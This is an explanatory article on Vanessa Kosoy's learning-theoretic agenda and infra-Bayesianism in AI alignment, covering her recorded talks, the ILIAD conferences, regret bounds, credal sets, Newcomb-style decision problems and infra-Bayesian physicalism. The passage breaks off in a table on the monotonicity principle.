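# Vanessa Kosoy's Talks on the Learning-Theoretic Agenda and Infra-Bayesianism

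## Which talks Kosoy gave, where, and what was recorded

Vanessa Kosoy is a mathematician in Israel who works on AI alignment, the problem of getting artificial intelligence to pursue what people actually want. She has received support from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the first organizations to study the dangers of advanced AI, and from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grantmaker. Her field is agent foundations, the mathematical and conceptual study of what agents are and how they reason, learn and decide. Her own research program in this field, the learning-theoretic agenda, aims to develop a mathematical theory of learning agents that researchers could use to prove guarantees about alignment. As part of that program, she and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a framework for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly.

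Kosoy publishes much of this work as long technical posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, two websites where alignment researchers discuss their ideas. She has also presented it in podcast interviews, a webinar, lectures for students and, according to the announcement, at the first ILIAD conference in 2024. Recordings of the interviews and lectures are easy to find, but recordings from the conference are not.

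### Her case for theory

Kosoy has a bachelor's degree in mathematics and taught herself much of the rest. She told Will Petillo in a video interview that she skipped academia for the software industry, where she worked mostly on computer vision, managed research and development, and had a startup. By chance, she came across a paper on general AI by Jürgen Schmidhuber and Marcus Hutter. She started posting her ideas on LessWrong, which led to invitations to workshops and eventually to pay from MIRI. The risk from AI became real to her once she could state it mathematically: if values are a utility function and an agent is whatever maximizes it, nothing in the mathematics makes a capable agent care about people.

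The interview is undated, but Kosoy mentions her 2023 overview of the agenda as recent and a war in Israel as current, which puts it around the end of 2023. By then MIRI had turned from mathematics to outreach and policy because its leaders thought too little time remained to develop a theory. Kosoy disagreed. She argued that even successful regulation would only delay dangerous AI, which leaves the question "buying us time for what?", and her answer was to develop the theory.

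Kosoy told Petillo that experiments are not enough, because nobody can reliably extrapolate from measurements without a theory behind them. A trend may hold for years and then break, or developers may switch to algorithms that behave differently. Companies can fix today's failures by trial and error because everyone survives them, but that won't work for a failure that kills everyone. She compared the situation with climate science, where physics explains why carbon dioxide warms the planet. Without that physics, people could argue forever about whether the correlation meant anything, and she thinks AI is in that position now.

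Kosoy also wants experiments, but thinks theory is more neglected. Theory also has an advantage here that it lacks in most sciences. Algorithms are mathematical objects, so a theorist can make progress on them without waiting for data.

Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) compares the hoped-for proof of alignment to security proofs in cryptography. Engineers can use a proof that a protocol is secure to see which assumptions they have to check, although the proof does not protect somebody who uses a birthday as a password. A proof of alignment would likewise replace a string of plausible steps, any of which might be wrong, with a list of assumptions about the real system.

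Kosoy described to Petillo three ways such a theory might come to apply to the systems that companies build. Researchers might one day explain deep learning mathematically and combine that explanation with a theory of agents. They might design new algorithms that they understand from the start. Or they might prove things about simple algorithms and build practical ones by analogy, as deep Q-learning, a method for training game-playing programs, is based on a simpler method that has a solid theory.

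The weak point is time, because Kosoy's optimism depends on AI capable of threatening human survival being several decades away, as she told Petillo she expected. In the overview she is fairly optimistic that the agenda leads to a solution but much less sure that the solution will come soon enough. She also conceded to Petillo that her kind of research had very little contact with experimental work. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, one commenter called the agenda underrated, asked who was thinking hard about what armies of automated alignment researchers should do, and suggested that solving Kosoy's problems could be one of their main tasks. Another commenter disagreed and rated safety work based on AIXI, the model of an ideal agent from which Kosoy starts, below agendas that rely on automating research. The first commenter's question is still fair, but it makes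 the theory valuable as a list of well-posed problems, a more modest claim than Kosoy's.

### The agenda in outline

Agent foundations also includes MIRI's older proof-based work and Scott Garrabrant's logical induction, a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. Kosoy's approach builds instead on learning theory, the mathematical study of how much data a learner needs and when it can succeed at all. She uses "agent" to mean any system, such as a human or an alien, that has goals, learns sophisticated models of the world around it and uses them to make long-term plans.

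She starts from AIXI, Hutter's model of an ideal agent. AIXI treats every computer program as a hypothesis about how the world works. It formalizes Occam's razor by giving shorter programs more weight. A program ℓ bits long gets a weight of roughly 2^(−ℓ), so a hypothesis that needs ten more bits starts out about a thousand times less likely. AIXI then updates the weights as observations come in and always takes the action with the highest expected reward.

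This ideal agent could never exist, and even if it did, it would leave much unexplained. Kosoy's overview groups the gaps into five problems.

The first is computation. Some of the programs AIXI considers never finish running, and no algorithm can determine which ones. Researchers have efficient methods for worlds with few states and no irreversible mistakes, but the real world has many states, and some mistakes in it can't be undone.

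The second is that AIXI does well on average over many possible worlds, while Kosoy wants guarantees that hold in the particular world the agent inhabits. Irreversible choices make such guarantees hard to get. Suppose that in one world action A leads permanently to a good state and action B permanently to a bad one, and that in another world the two are swapped. An agent can find out which world it is in only by acting, and by then it may be stuck in the bad state, so no learner can be guaranteed to do well in both.

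Third, AIXI's goal depends only on what it observes. A person can care how many people have malaria without meeting one of them, and a theory of agents should be able to express such a goal.

The fourth problem is that AIXI's hypotheses take the agent's point of view. They predict the agent's own observations, but physicists call a theory simple when its equations for particles or fields are simple. Rewriting those equations as predictions about the colors reaching someone's retina would make them extremely complicated. Kosoy tries to deal with this through infra-Bayesian physicalism, an extension of infra-Bayesianism that gives the agent no privileged place in the world.

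Finally, a theory should be able to recognize existing agents, including imperfect ones such as humans. This is hard because any behavior is optimal for a goal that rewards exactly that behavior. An AI trying to work out what people want by watching them would need a way to rule out such goals.

Kosoy complains that people often confuse the whole agenda with infra-Bayesianism, which bears mainly on the second and fourth problems. They also ask her what each separate puzzle has to do with alignment. She answers that, for any aspect of intelligent agency that nobody understands, an AI without it is probably too weak to protect humanity from other AIs. If an AI has it, nobody knows why or how it works, and the AI is probably misaligned, since alignment is a small target. The first half of this argument works only for readers who already agree that safety requires building a powerful protector.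 Someone who hopes to rely on weaker systems and good regulation can accept the second half and still not work on many of the puzzles.

### ILIAD and the conferences that followed

ILIAD, a conference on the mathematical side of AI alignment, first met from 28 August to 3 September 2024 at Lighthaven in Berkeley, California. *Announcing ILIAD* advertised a five-day event for more than 100 people, although the dates span seven days. *Proceedings of ILIAD* (Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel, 2025) later put the attendance at about 120.

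The organizers ran it partly as an "unconference", in which participants propose and lead their own sessions. Beside these they planned five tracks:

- computational mechanics, which studies how complex systems store and process information, led by Paul Riechers;
- singular learning theory, a mathematical account of Bayesian learning that researchers apply to neural networks, led by Jesse Hoogland;
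- agent foundations, led by Daniel Hermann;
- causal incentives, which uses models of cause and effect to work out what an agent has reason to do, led by Tom Everitt;
- "How It All Fits Together", on the bigger picture, led by John Wentworth.

The announcement listed Kosoy as one of eleven confirmed speakers. She led none of the tracks, and the organizers did not link her to any of them. No title, abstract, slides or recording of a session by her has been found. Her other work is not a safe guide to her subject, since speakers at an unconference can talk about whatever they like.

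The second ILIAD, called ODYSSEY, took place at Lighthaven from 25 to 29 August 2025. *Announcing ILIAD2* lists six attendees and the conference's own page lists fourteen, but Kosoy is on neither list. Longterm Wiki's *ILIAD Conference on AI Safety and Governance* keeps a copy of that page. She may still have attended, since more than 100 people came and the two lists differ. Garrabrant and the physicist James Crutchfield, for example, appear only on the first. *Announcing: ILIADIII: AENEID* names no speakers for the third ILIAD, which the organizers scheduled for 3 to 7 August 2026 and expected to draw 150 to 200 people.

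There is also a smaller series of Agent Foundations conferences. In *Announcing: Agent Foundations 2026 at CMU*, Udell, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2025) invited applications for the third, a meeting of about 35 people at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh from 2 to 6 March 2026. Learning theory was one of its six topics, so Kosoy's work would have fitted, but the organizers named no speakers. *Research Reflections*, a participant's essay about an earlier Agent Foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon in spring 2025, doesn't mention her, but it is about the writer's own conversations and wasn't meant to list everyone who came.

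### The interviews, lectures and webinar

The table sets out Kosoy's known talks and interviews. For the podcast episodes the date is that of publication.

| Event | Date | Did it take place? | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| First AXRP interview | 10 March 2021 | Yes | Video and transcript |
| Second AXRP interview | 5 April 2022 | Yes | Audio and transcript |
| Petillo interview | Around the end of 2023 | Yes | Video and transcript |
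| Talk on metacognitive agents | Before October 2024 | Yes | Yes |
| Lectures for MATS scholars | Winter 2024 cohort | Yes | YouTube playlist, published October 2024 |
| ILIAD session | 28 August to 3 September 2024 | Announced only | None known |
| ALIGN webinar | By 22 February 2025 | Yes, going by the event page | None known |
| Statistical learning theory course | By October 2025 | Yes | YouTube videos, published October 2025 |

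On AXRP, the AI X-risk Research Podcast, Daniel Filan interviews researchers about their work. Its listeners follow AI safety but need not know the mathematics, and Filan stops to ask for definitions. In the first interview, Filan (2021) asked Kosoy about infra-Bayesianism. They discussed why ordinary probability theory struggles when none of an agent's hypotheses is true, how sets of probability distributions help, and how this relates to puzzles in which somebody predicts the agent's choice. *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy* advertised a gathering that LessWrong users arranged around the episode, with half an hour of listening and an hour and a half of discussion.

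A year later, Kosoy discussed infra-Bayesian physicalism with Filan (2022) in *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. Filan said many people were putting off reading her posts because they looked "a bit mathy", and asked her why they were worth the effort. Petillo also aimed his interview at beginners. It is the easiest introduction to Kosoy's motives, but it contains much less of the mathematics.

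Kosoy also lectured to the scholars she was mentoring in MATS, a mentoring program for alignment researchers, and released the recordings for anyone who wants to learn the agenda. She apologized for the poor sound. The lectures leave out two large subjects, infra-Bayesian physicalism and metacognitive agents, which are agents that reason about their own thinking. She covers metacognitive agents in the older recorded talk.

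Kosoy gave a webinar on physicalism for the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN), speaking in English to an audience in Japan and elsewhere. The program allowed 45 minutes for the talk and ten for questions, which participants could ask in Japanese. The organizers said she would introduce the framework and discuss how it bears on what in the world an agent's values refer to, on reasoning about one's own existence, and on a theory by which an AI could learn human values. The event page lists 61 attendees, though some may have registered without joining the call. There is no known video of the webinar, so the 2022 AXRP interview is the fullest recording of her explaining physicalism.

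The most recent recordings come from a course on statistical learning theory, the mathematics of how learners generalize from data, which Kosoy ran with Gergely Szucs and Alex Flint. The course was for people who wanted to do research on the agenda but lacked the background, and it is a good place for such newcomers to start. The videos cover the lectures and homework discussions, and the assignments and lecture notes are also online. Readers who only want to know what infra-Bayesianism is can start with the 2021 interview instead.

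## Learning when every hypothesis is wrong

Learning theorists usually prove their results assuming realizability, meaning that the true environment is among the hypotheses the learner considers. A Bayesian learner such as AIXI starts from a prior, its initial weighting of the hypotheses. If one of them describes the world exactly, the learner's predictions come to match what happens. In the first AXRP interview, Kosoy explained that no comparable guarantee holds when all the hypotheses are wrong. Some results still hold if the environment settles into a stable statistical pattern, but she considers that too strong an assumption for the real world.

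Adding more hypotheses does not remove the problem. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, notes that the no-free-lunch theorems of learning theory prevent an agent from treating every environment as possible. The agent also has to calculate with its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent, but the real world contains the agent and much else. Even a perfect model of the agent alone would lead to a paradox, because the agent could look up its predicted next action and do the opposite. In the abstract for a talk scheduled for 27 November 2025 at the University of Sydney, Kosoy wrote that, outside toy problems, almost every real-world phenomenon is nonrealizable.

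Her example for Filan was an infinite sequence of bits in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule that a computer could find. Any single probability distribution also includes predictions about the odd bits, and those predictions will be wrong. Infra-Bayesianism allows a hypothesis that makes predictions about only the even bits.

### Regret and traps

Theorists measure a learner by its regret, the gap between the reward it got and the reward the best policy would have guaranteed if the learner had known the right hypothesis from the start. Every learner has some regret, because exploring takes time. A class of hypotheses is learnable if a single learner's average regret per round shrinks toward zero over time under every hypothesis in the class.

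Traps (mistakes that no later action can undo) can make a class unlearnable, as in the earlier example of two worlds with opposite permanent consequences. David Matolcsi, who studied infra-Bayesianism as a MATS scholar, wrote a technical assessment of it, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* (2023). He calls traps a big open question for both theories, since the real world is full of them, above all death. Theorems in both theories therefore exclude traps, for instance by assuming that the learner can always get from any state of the world to any other.

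Even without traps, a learner with low regret on a class can still do badly in worlds outside it. Matolcsi illustrates this with bandits, where the outcome of each round depends only on the action, or "arm", that the learner picks in that round. Suppose one action is always worse than the other, and a learner plays the worse one as long as its observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1. Once the pattern breaks, it switches permanently to the better action. If the observations are coin flips, it plays the worse action only about twice on average, so its regret is tiny. But in a world where the observations alternate forever, it never stops playing the worse action. A broader class could include alternating sequences, but some other simple pattern would still lie outside it.

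### Sets of probabilities

In infra-Bayesianism, each hypothesis is a credal set, a closed convex set of probability distributions, any of which may describe the world. "Convex" means that if two distributions are in the set, so is every mixture of them, and "closed" means that the set includes its boundary. The true distribution may change from round to round as long as it stays in the set. For the bit sequence, the set contains every distribution in which the even-numbered bits are certain to be 0.

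The lower expectation of a policy is its smallest expected reward over the distributions in the credal set. An infra-Bayesian agent chooses the policy with the highest lower expectation, which is the maximin rule of decision theory. The original *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020) calls whatever picks the worst case "Murphy". Murphy is a device for calculating a guarantee, and an agent without a real adversary will earn more than that guarantee.

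A learner must choose between two arms. Arm A gives a reward of 1 with some probability between 0.3 and 0.8, and otherwise 0. The learner knows nothing more about that probability. Arm B always gives a reward of 0.4. A Bayesian with a uniform prior over the interval expects 0.55 from A, so it chooses A. An infra-Bayesian whose only hypothesis is the whole interval compares A's lower expectation, 0.3, with B's 0.4 and chooses B.

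Over 100 rounds, the best guarantee is 100 × 0.4 = 40. A learner that averages 0.35 earns 35, so its regret is 5. This standard is lenient, because if A had in fact paid with probability 0.8 throughout, someone who knew that would have earned 80, and the learner's regret relative to that would be 45.

When Murphy gives more than the guaranteed reward, the extra also counts toward the learner's average. Suppose that A pays 80 percent of the time for 100 rounds and 30 percent of the time afterward, and that a learner always plays the arm with the best average so far. It will stay with A for about 400 rounds after the drop. By then it has earned 80 + 120 = 200 in 500 rounds, or 0.4 a round, so it has not fallen below the guarantee. Matolcsi uses this reasoning to show that classes of infra-Bayesian bandits are always learnable, using a learner that plays the arm with the best record and tries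 the others less and less often.

An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst only within each hypothesis. It has a prior over the hypotheses, as a Bayesian does, and uses it to average their lower expectations. If it gave equal weight to the hypothesis that A pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.8 and to a second one that puts the probability between 0.6 and 0.8, A would be worth (0.3 + 0.6)/2 = 0.45. The agent would then take A.

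Updating a set of distributions is harder than updating a single one. Kosoy told Filan that the obvious method, applying Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set, can make an agent abandon its own plan. For example, one third of the balls in an urn are red, and the rest are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball and tells the agent whether it is yellow. If the ball is yellow, the agent wins 1. Otherwise, the agent bets on red or black and wins 1 if the bet is correct.

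Planning ahead, the agent should bet on black, because black and yellow together have a probability of exactly 2/3, while red and yellow together may have only 1/3. But once the agent hears "not yellow", the updated probability of black could be as low as 0, while that of red is at least 1/3, so the maximin rule now favors red.

Kosoy and Appel's remedy is to attach two numbers to each distribution. The multiplier is how likely the agent was to end up in its present situation, and the constant is the reward it expected in the others. In the urn, the constant is the probability of yellow, and adding it back makes the agent bet on black again. The full theory therefore uses objects more general than credal sets, but credal sets are enough for the main results so far.

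### What has been proved

*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025) applies the idea to bandits that may have infinitely many arms. Each arm has a credal set, and every outcome comes from some distribution in it. The learner knows only a family of hypotheses about these sets. Nature can choose a different distribution each round, based on everything that has happened so far, including the arm the learner has just picked.

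One of her examples is a city setting its traffic lights. Residents drive to the beach or the cinema, and a third road crosses both routes. The average number of leisure trips and the average traffic on the crossing road are constant but unknown. How the trips divide between beach and cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves, so the model makes no assumption about it. Standard theory doesn't cover this case, because stochastic bandits need a fixed distribution for each arm, and adversarial bandits need either few arms or rewards that vary smoothly from arm to arm. Drivers may suddenly change their habits when a light's timing crosses some threshold, so the rewards may not vary smoothly.

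Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB, keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data and optimistically selects the one whose best arm has the highest lower expectation. It plays that arm repeatedly until the average outcome is informative enough to narrow the set, then discards the hypotheses that do not fit and selects again. If the selected hypothesis is right, the learner earns on average at least that lower expectation, so earning much less is evidence against the hypothesis.

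She proved that the expected regret after N rounds grows no faster than √N, up to logarithmic factors. The bound on regret per round therefore shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so a hundred times as many rounds cut it to about a tenth. Classical linear bandits, in which the average reward is a linear function of unknown parameters, have the same rate.

The factor multiplying √N can be very large, though. It is R × D_Z² × D_W^(5/6) / S, where D_Z is the dimension of the hypothesis space, D_W counts the linear conditions on each credal set, and R and S describe the geometry of the problem. Kosoy showed in her master's thesis that any comparable bound must depend on R and S. In another of her examples, a doctor adjusts a patient's medicines every month to control three symptoms, one of them unpredictable. Her values (R at most 12, S = 1, D_Z = 10 and D_W = 5) give a factor of about 4,600, ignoring constants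 and logarithms. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no learner can lose more than N in N rounds, so a bound of 4,600√N is informative only after about 21 million months. The algorithm may do far better in practice, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

The theorem also requires the credal sets to be affine, or flat, meaning that a set containing two points also contains the whole line through them, as far as the space of possible outcomes extends. This is stronger than convexity, which requires only the segment between the points. An equation such as "beach trips and cinema trips add up to 0.6 on average" defines a flat set, but an inequality usually does not. When the learner sees only its reward, the possible averages form a segment, whose only flat subsets are single points and the entire segment. Arm A's interval from 0.3 to 0.8 is neither, so the theorem does not cover the two-arm example.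 This matters little with only two arms, because the methods for adversarial bandits already work.

Kosoy writes that she assumes flatness only because it makes a bound much easier to derive, and that inequalities on the expected reward often have poor bounds. The way her algorithm learns suggests a reason for the poor bounds. With an equation, an average outcome places the true parameters near a particular subspace, which narrows the search in a known direction. But nature can satisfy an inequality with averages well inside the permitted range, where they fit many hypotheses at once.

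Appel and Kosoy went further with infra-Bayesian decision-estimation theory, which LessWrong's *Infra-Bayesianism* index dates to April 2025. It builds on work by Dylan Foster and colleagues, who measure how much reward a learner must give up to learn a given amount about its environment. From this measure, Foster's group derived nearly optimal regret bounds for a wide range of problems. Appel and Kosoy obtained analogous but slightly looser bounds for credal sets. The new theory covers reinforcement learning as well as bandits, so an action can change the state of the world for the rest of an episode. In two special cases, linear bandits and reinforcement learning with finitely many states, they improved on the best known bounds. They did not address how much computation their algorithm needs.

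Much like Garrabrant's logical induction, the algorithm forms its beliefs through a simulated betting market. Each hypothesis is a bettor, and the algorithm combines the bettors' views into one forecast. A bettor gains wealth when the outcomes fit its credal set better than they fit the forecast. It neither gains nor loses when the forecast already lies inside its set, so a hypothesis about the even bits loses nothing by not predicting the odd ones.

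### Matolcsi's objections and Kosoy's replies

Matolcsi agreed that realizability is a real problem, but in 2023 he called the available guarantees "pretty weak". The learner that plays badly while its observations alternate can still have low infra-Bayesian regret on bandits. In his version, some observations are bad for the learner. Murphy would need close control over the observations to keep them alternating, but could do more harm by using that control to make them all bad.

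Partial hypotheses do help in a harder case. Suppose the harmful observation appears in every round whose number is square-free, meaning not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1. Classical models with finitely many states give this sequence almost no probability, so a classical learner may behave foolishly when it appears. An infra-Bayesian can have the hypothesis that every fourth and every ninth observation is harmless, with the rest left unspecified. Under this hypothesis, Murphy could impose the harmful observation in 2/3 of all rounds. In the square-free sequence it appears in 6/π² of them, or about 61 percent. Murphy would accept this reduction of about six percentage points if it made the learner err in every round, because with Matolcsi's numbers the errors would hurt the learner more. A learner with low regret under this hypothesis therefore cannot err in every round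 of the square-free sequence.

Matolcsi also thought the contrast with Bayesian learners was less sharp than Kosoy's bit-sequence example suggests. In 2011 Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane proved that an ideal predictor with AIXI's preference for short programs learns that the even bits are fixed, whatever the odd bits are. So the example shows that Bayesian theory lacks a general guarantee, but the best-known ideal Bayesian handles it well. When Matolcsi wrote, nobody knew whether the result still held if the even bits were random with a fixed bias.

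In his most vivid objection, an agent has learned that a hot stove burns, and it assumes the worst about everything it cannot model. Then the rain stops and it finds a coin. If this good luck outweighs the pain of a burn, Murphy could not have arranged it just to trick the agent, and none of the agent's hypotheses explains it. The regret bound then no longer rules out touching the stove.

One proposed fix is to add hypotheses that limit the average harm from everything except the stove. Matolcsi asked over what period the agent should take the average. If good and bad spells kept getting longer, a limit on the average over any fixed period would fail. But allowing hypotheses that refer to the agent's whole lifespan would make learning impossible. One of them might be that a stove burns the agent for half its life and then turns things to gold, which the agent could test only by getting burned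 for that long.

Kosoy replied that an agent touches the stove in order to explore, and that the first chemists may have looked just as foolish. Matolcsi answered that his agent had already finished exploring the stove, and that a change in the weather should not make it explore the stove again. Kosoy then agreed that a regret bound does not rule out this behavior, though she expected a natural optimistic algorithm to avoid it unless some plausible hypothesis made touching the stove worthwhile. She proposed a stricter requirement but soon withdrew it, because two true hypotheses, one more detailed than the other, can have no optimal policy in common. She tentatively concluded that an agent with a rich enough prior may never be entitled to say it has learned that the stove always burns.

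In a later LessWrong comment, Kosoy gave a better answer to the charge that worst-case reasoning is too pessimistic. Kosoy argued that an infra-Bayesian learner favors optimistic hypotheses, so it assumes the worst about a shrinking part of the world. If that part were not really adversarial, some simple policy could exploit it, and the learner can hold the hypothesis that this policy guarantees the resulting reward.

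This answer depends on the learner having hypotheses narrower than the wide interval. In the two-arm example, suppose the learner also has four hypotheses that A pays with a probability of exactly 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8. An optimistic learner starts from 0.8 and tries A. If A pays 70 percent of the time, the learner settles on 0.7 and keeps playing A. If A pays 30 percent of the time, the learner drops all four and moves to B, having lost about 0.1 a round while testing A. A learner with only the wide interval would play B forever and never learn how often A pays.

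So much depends on the set of hypotheses, and Matolcsi suspected that it would have to be unrealistically large and detailed. Kosoy thought it natural to assume that a prior can be both rich and manageable. She pointed to deep learning, in which simple algorithms succeed across many domains, and suggested that agents could represent some hypotheses symbolically, as people seem to do. Gelb's later series of posts, *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, describes one way to make hypotheses smaller, though it doesn't settle which ones an agent needs. An agent can group many detailed states of the world together, leave open what happens inside each group, and still have a performance guarantee for the detailed world.

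In a less technical review published the same day, Matolcsi added that infra-Bayesianism had produced surprisingly few results, though he thought the output impressive for two people working on hard problems. The 2025 papers address much of that complaint. They also support Kosoy's reply about pessimism, since her bandit paper proves that an optimistic learner works, at least with flat credal sets. Neither paper identifies a class of hypotheses that is broad enough for the real world and small enough to compute with. Both also avoid traps, because no state of the world carries over from one round or episode to the next.

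The papers also do not address Matolcsi's doubt about whether the theory will be relevant in time. He expects the first dangerous AIs to be messy collections of heuristics, about as close to an ideal agent as Napoleon was. He does not think knowing the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian agents would have helped a British general predict Napoleon's next move.

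## Predictors, physics and the user's values

Some worlds are too complicated for an agent to describe because they contain something that predicts the agent. If the predictor simulates the agent, the agent cannot also simulate the predictor. Kosoy told Filan in the second AXRP interview that realizability therefore fails in such worlds.

### Newcomb's problem

The standard example is Newcomb's problem. Box A visibly holds $1,000, and Box B is closed. Omega, a perfect predictor, has put $1,000,000 in Box B if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent can take Box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). Causal decision theory, which evaluates an action only by its effects, recommends two-boxing because the choice can't change what is already in the boxes. Evidential decision theory treats the choice as evidence about the contents and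 recommends one-boxing.

Gelb's *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) turns the puzzle into an infra-Bayesian hypothesis, with help from a video lecture by Kosoy on the subject. Credal sets are not quite enough for this, so Gelb also uses "contributions", which are like probability distributions but may sum to less than 1. The missing probability stands for a logical contradiction. Gelb works with losses instead of rewards, so the agent chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case expected loss, and missing probability adds no loss.

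The hypothesis works as follows:

1. Each state of the world records the policy Omega has predicted, along with what the agent has observed so far.
2. At the start, the predicted policy is completely open, so Murphy can choose it.
3. If the agent acts as predicted, the boxes pay out according to the rules. If it does anything else, the situation is contradictory and its probability vanishes.

With a loss of 0 for getting $1,000,000 and 1 for getting $1,000, the possibilities are:

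| The agent takes | Omega predicted one-boxing | Omega predicted two-boxing | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box B only | $1,000,000, loss 0 | Contradiction, loss 0 | 0 |
| Both boxes | Contradiction, loss 0 | $1,000, loss 1 | 1 |

One-boxing has the smaller worst-case loss. A two-boxer cannot leave with $1,001,000, because Murphy gains nothing from a contradiction and will choose the correct prediction instead. If the game repeats and this hypothesis is in the learner's class, the learner can achieve low regret only by learning to one-box.

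Evidential decision theory gives the same answer here, but it fails in a puzzle called XOR blackmail. A house has a 1 percent chance of termites, which would cost the owner $1,000,000. A blackmailer who knows whether there are termites, and can predict whether the owner will pay, sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if there are no termites and the owner will pay, or there are termites and the owner won't. An owner who would pay gets the letter 99 percent of the time and loses an average of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. An owner who would refuse loses an average of $10,000. Evidential decision theory recommends paying, since paying is evidence that the house has no termites. Causal decision theory and Gelb's agent refuse.

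Both classical theories fail in counterfactual mugging. Omega flips a coin and asks the agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, Omega gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying earns $4,950 on average, yet an agent following either theory refuses once the coin has landed heads. Gelb's agent pays because it evaluates whole policies.

Her method fails on one version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. Omega fills Box B only if it predicts that the agent would leave the $1,000 behind if it saw Box B full. The best policy is to leave the $1,000 in that case. But Murphy can choose the prediction that the agent would take both boxes. Box B is then empty, so the agent can't show that the prediction was wrong, and no contradiction arises. The agent learns to expect an empty box, whatever it would do with a full one.

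Gelb calls the missing condition pseudocausality. A problem satisfies it if at least one optimal policy can't be made worse by changing only what it does in situations that never arise under the changed policy. She proves that when the condition holds, the best loss under the hypothesis approaches the best loss in the actual problem over many repetitions. Policies that are optimal for the hypothesis in the long run are then also optimal for the problem.

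The failing case can be fixed with a little noise, by having Omega also fill Box B 1 percent of the time for an agent that would take both boxes. Then, if Murphy falsely predicts that an agent would take both, the agent sometimes sees a full box and contradicts the prediction by leaving the $1,000. Each round in which Murphy maintains the false prediction keeps only 99 percent of the probability, so less than 1 percent is left after 500 rounds. Over enough rounds, Murphy does better with the correct prediction, and leaving the $1,000 becomes optimal.

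Functional decision theory, which asks what output of the agent's decision procedure would be best, gets all these puzzles right, including the one Gelb's method fails. She argues that the advantage of the infra-Bayesian version is that a learning agent can run it as code. That is feasible for small puzzles, but every state includes a whole policy, and an agent with two actions and 20 possible situations has more than a million policies for Omega to predict.

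### Finding oneself in a physical world

In Gelb's models, as in AIXI, the agent is Cartesian, meaning that it stands outside the world and exchanges actions and observations with it. To use the laws of physics as a hypothesis, a Cartesian agent has to add bridge rules, which translate physical states into its observations and its actions into physical changes.

In *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism*, Kosoy and Appel (2021) suspect that these rules are more complicated than the laws of physics. They consider the objection that an ideal learner would make only a modest number of wrong predictions before learning the rules, but answer that complexity can cause practical learners to make many more errors. For example, a learner that has to guess a password of n binary digits needs on the order of 2^n attempts, or about a million for 20 digits.

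Bridge rules also make absurd hypotheses look reasonable. Suppose somebody throws a towel over an AI's camera. The hypothesis "physics is normal until every pixel goes black, and then a constant of nature changes" is only slightly longer than "physics is normal", because all-black is a simple pattern of pixels. A Cartesian AI would therefore take this hypothesis seriously. But a law written in physical terms would need to be very long to make the same exception, because a covered camera is a complicated arrangement of matter.

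A physicalist hypothesis has no bridge rules. It consists of:

- Φ, the set of possible physical states or histories of the universe, which each hypothesis can describe in its own terms;
- Γ, the set of all ways of assigning outputs to programs, so that 7 × 9 comes out as 63 in some of its elements and as 42 in others;
- Θ, a joint belief about Γ and Φ, in the form of a set of contributions.

The belief has to be joint because physical facts can depend on computations, as the number on a calculator's screen depends on what 7 × 9 is.

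Kosoy and Appel use an operation called the bridge transform to work out which programs the universe is running. It turns Θ into a belief about triples (y, α, x), where y is an assignment of outputs, x is a physical state, and α is the set of assignments compatible with the physical facts. The universe is running a program if that program has the same output in every assignment in α. If the output varies within α, nothing physical depends on which output is right.

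In a simple example, an agent has no idea whether a program outputs 0 or 1, but believes that a lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.2 if it is 0. The lamp's two distributions overlap by 0.2 for "on" and 0.1 for "off", a total of 0.3. Kosoy and Appel prove that this overlap is the highest possible probability that the program is not running, so the universe runs it with probability at least 0.7. The program would certainly be running if the lamp always showed the output, but might not be running at all if the lamp didn't depend on the output.

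This requires infra-Bayesian uncertainty. The test compares what the world would be like under a program's different possible outputs, so the hypothesis must leave the output open. Kosoy explained in the discussion below the article that under an ordinary Bayesian hypothesis, more or less every program counts as running.

An agent finds itself by applying the test to its own source code, a program that takes a history of observations and returns an action. In Kosoy's example for Filan, the agent wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room. It imagines that it would raise its left hand on seeing one, then imagines that it would raise its right hand instead. If the physical world would differ between the two cases, the universe is running the agent's program with a red room as input, and the agent should expect to see one. The number of copies that see the same thing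 makes no difference. Kosoy thinks that number isn't well defined, because nobody can say whether a computer that does every step twice to catch errors contains one copy or two.

The agent's loss depends on which programs are running and what they output, so the agent can care about people it never observes. This account of value requires computationalism, the view that a simulation of a thing is as good as the thing, so anyone who thinks simulated trees are not trees will have to reject the account. Filan asked about a quantum universe in which a computer simulates a classical one, and a classical universe in which a computer simulates a quantum one. Kosoy agreed that a physicalist agent could not prefer one to the other.

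### The monotonicity principle

When the lamp ignores the program, the original bridge transform still doesn't rule out that the program is running. Kosoy and Appel designed it this way because a more detailed description of the universe could always reveal further computations, perhaps at a scale smaller than any known particle. An agent can therefore never be sure that a program isn't running, though it can be sure that one is.

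Combined with worst-case reasoning, this leads to the monotonicity principle, under which the agent cannot prefer fewer computations to be running. Suppose an agent likes being in a green room and hates being in a red one. The numbers below are invented, and the last column follows from a rule that Kosoy and Appel prove. Since more programs may be running than the agent can detect, it rates each situation as low as the worst situation in which at least those programs run.

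| Experiences the universe is known to run | Loss the agent would assign | Loss that guides its choices |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Red only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Green only | 0.2 | 0.6 |
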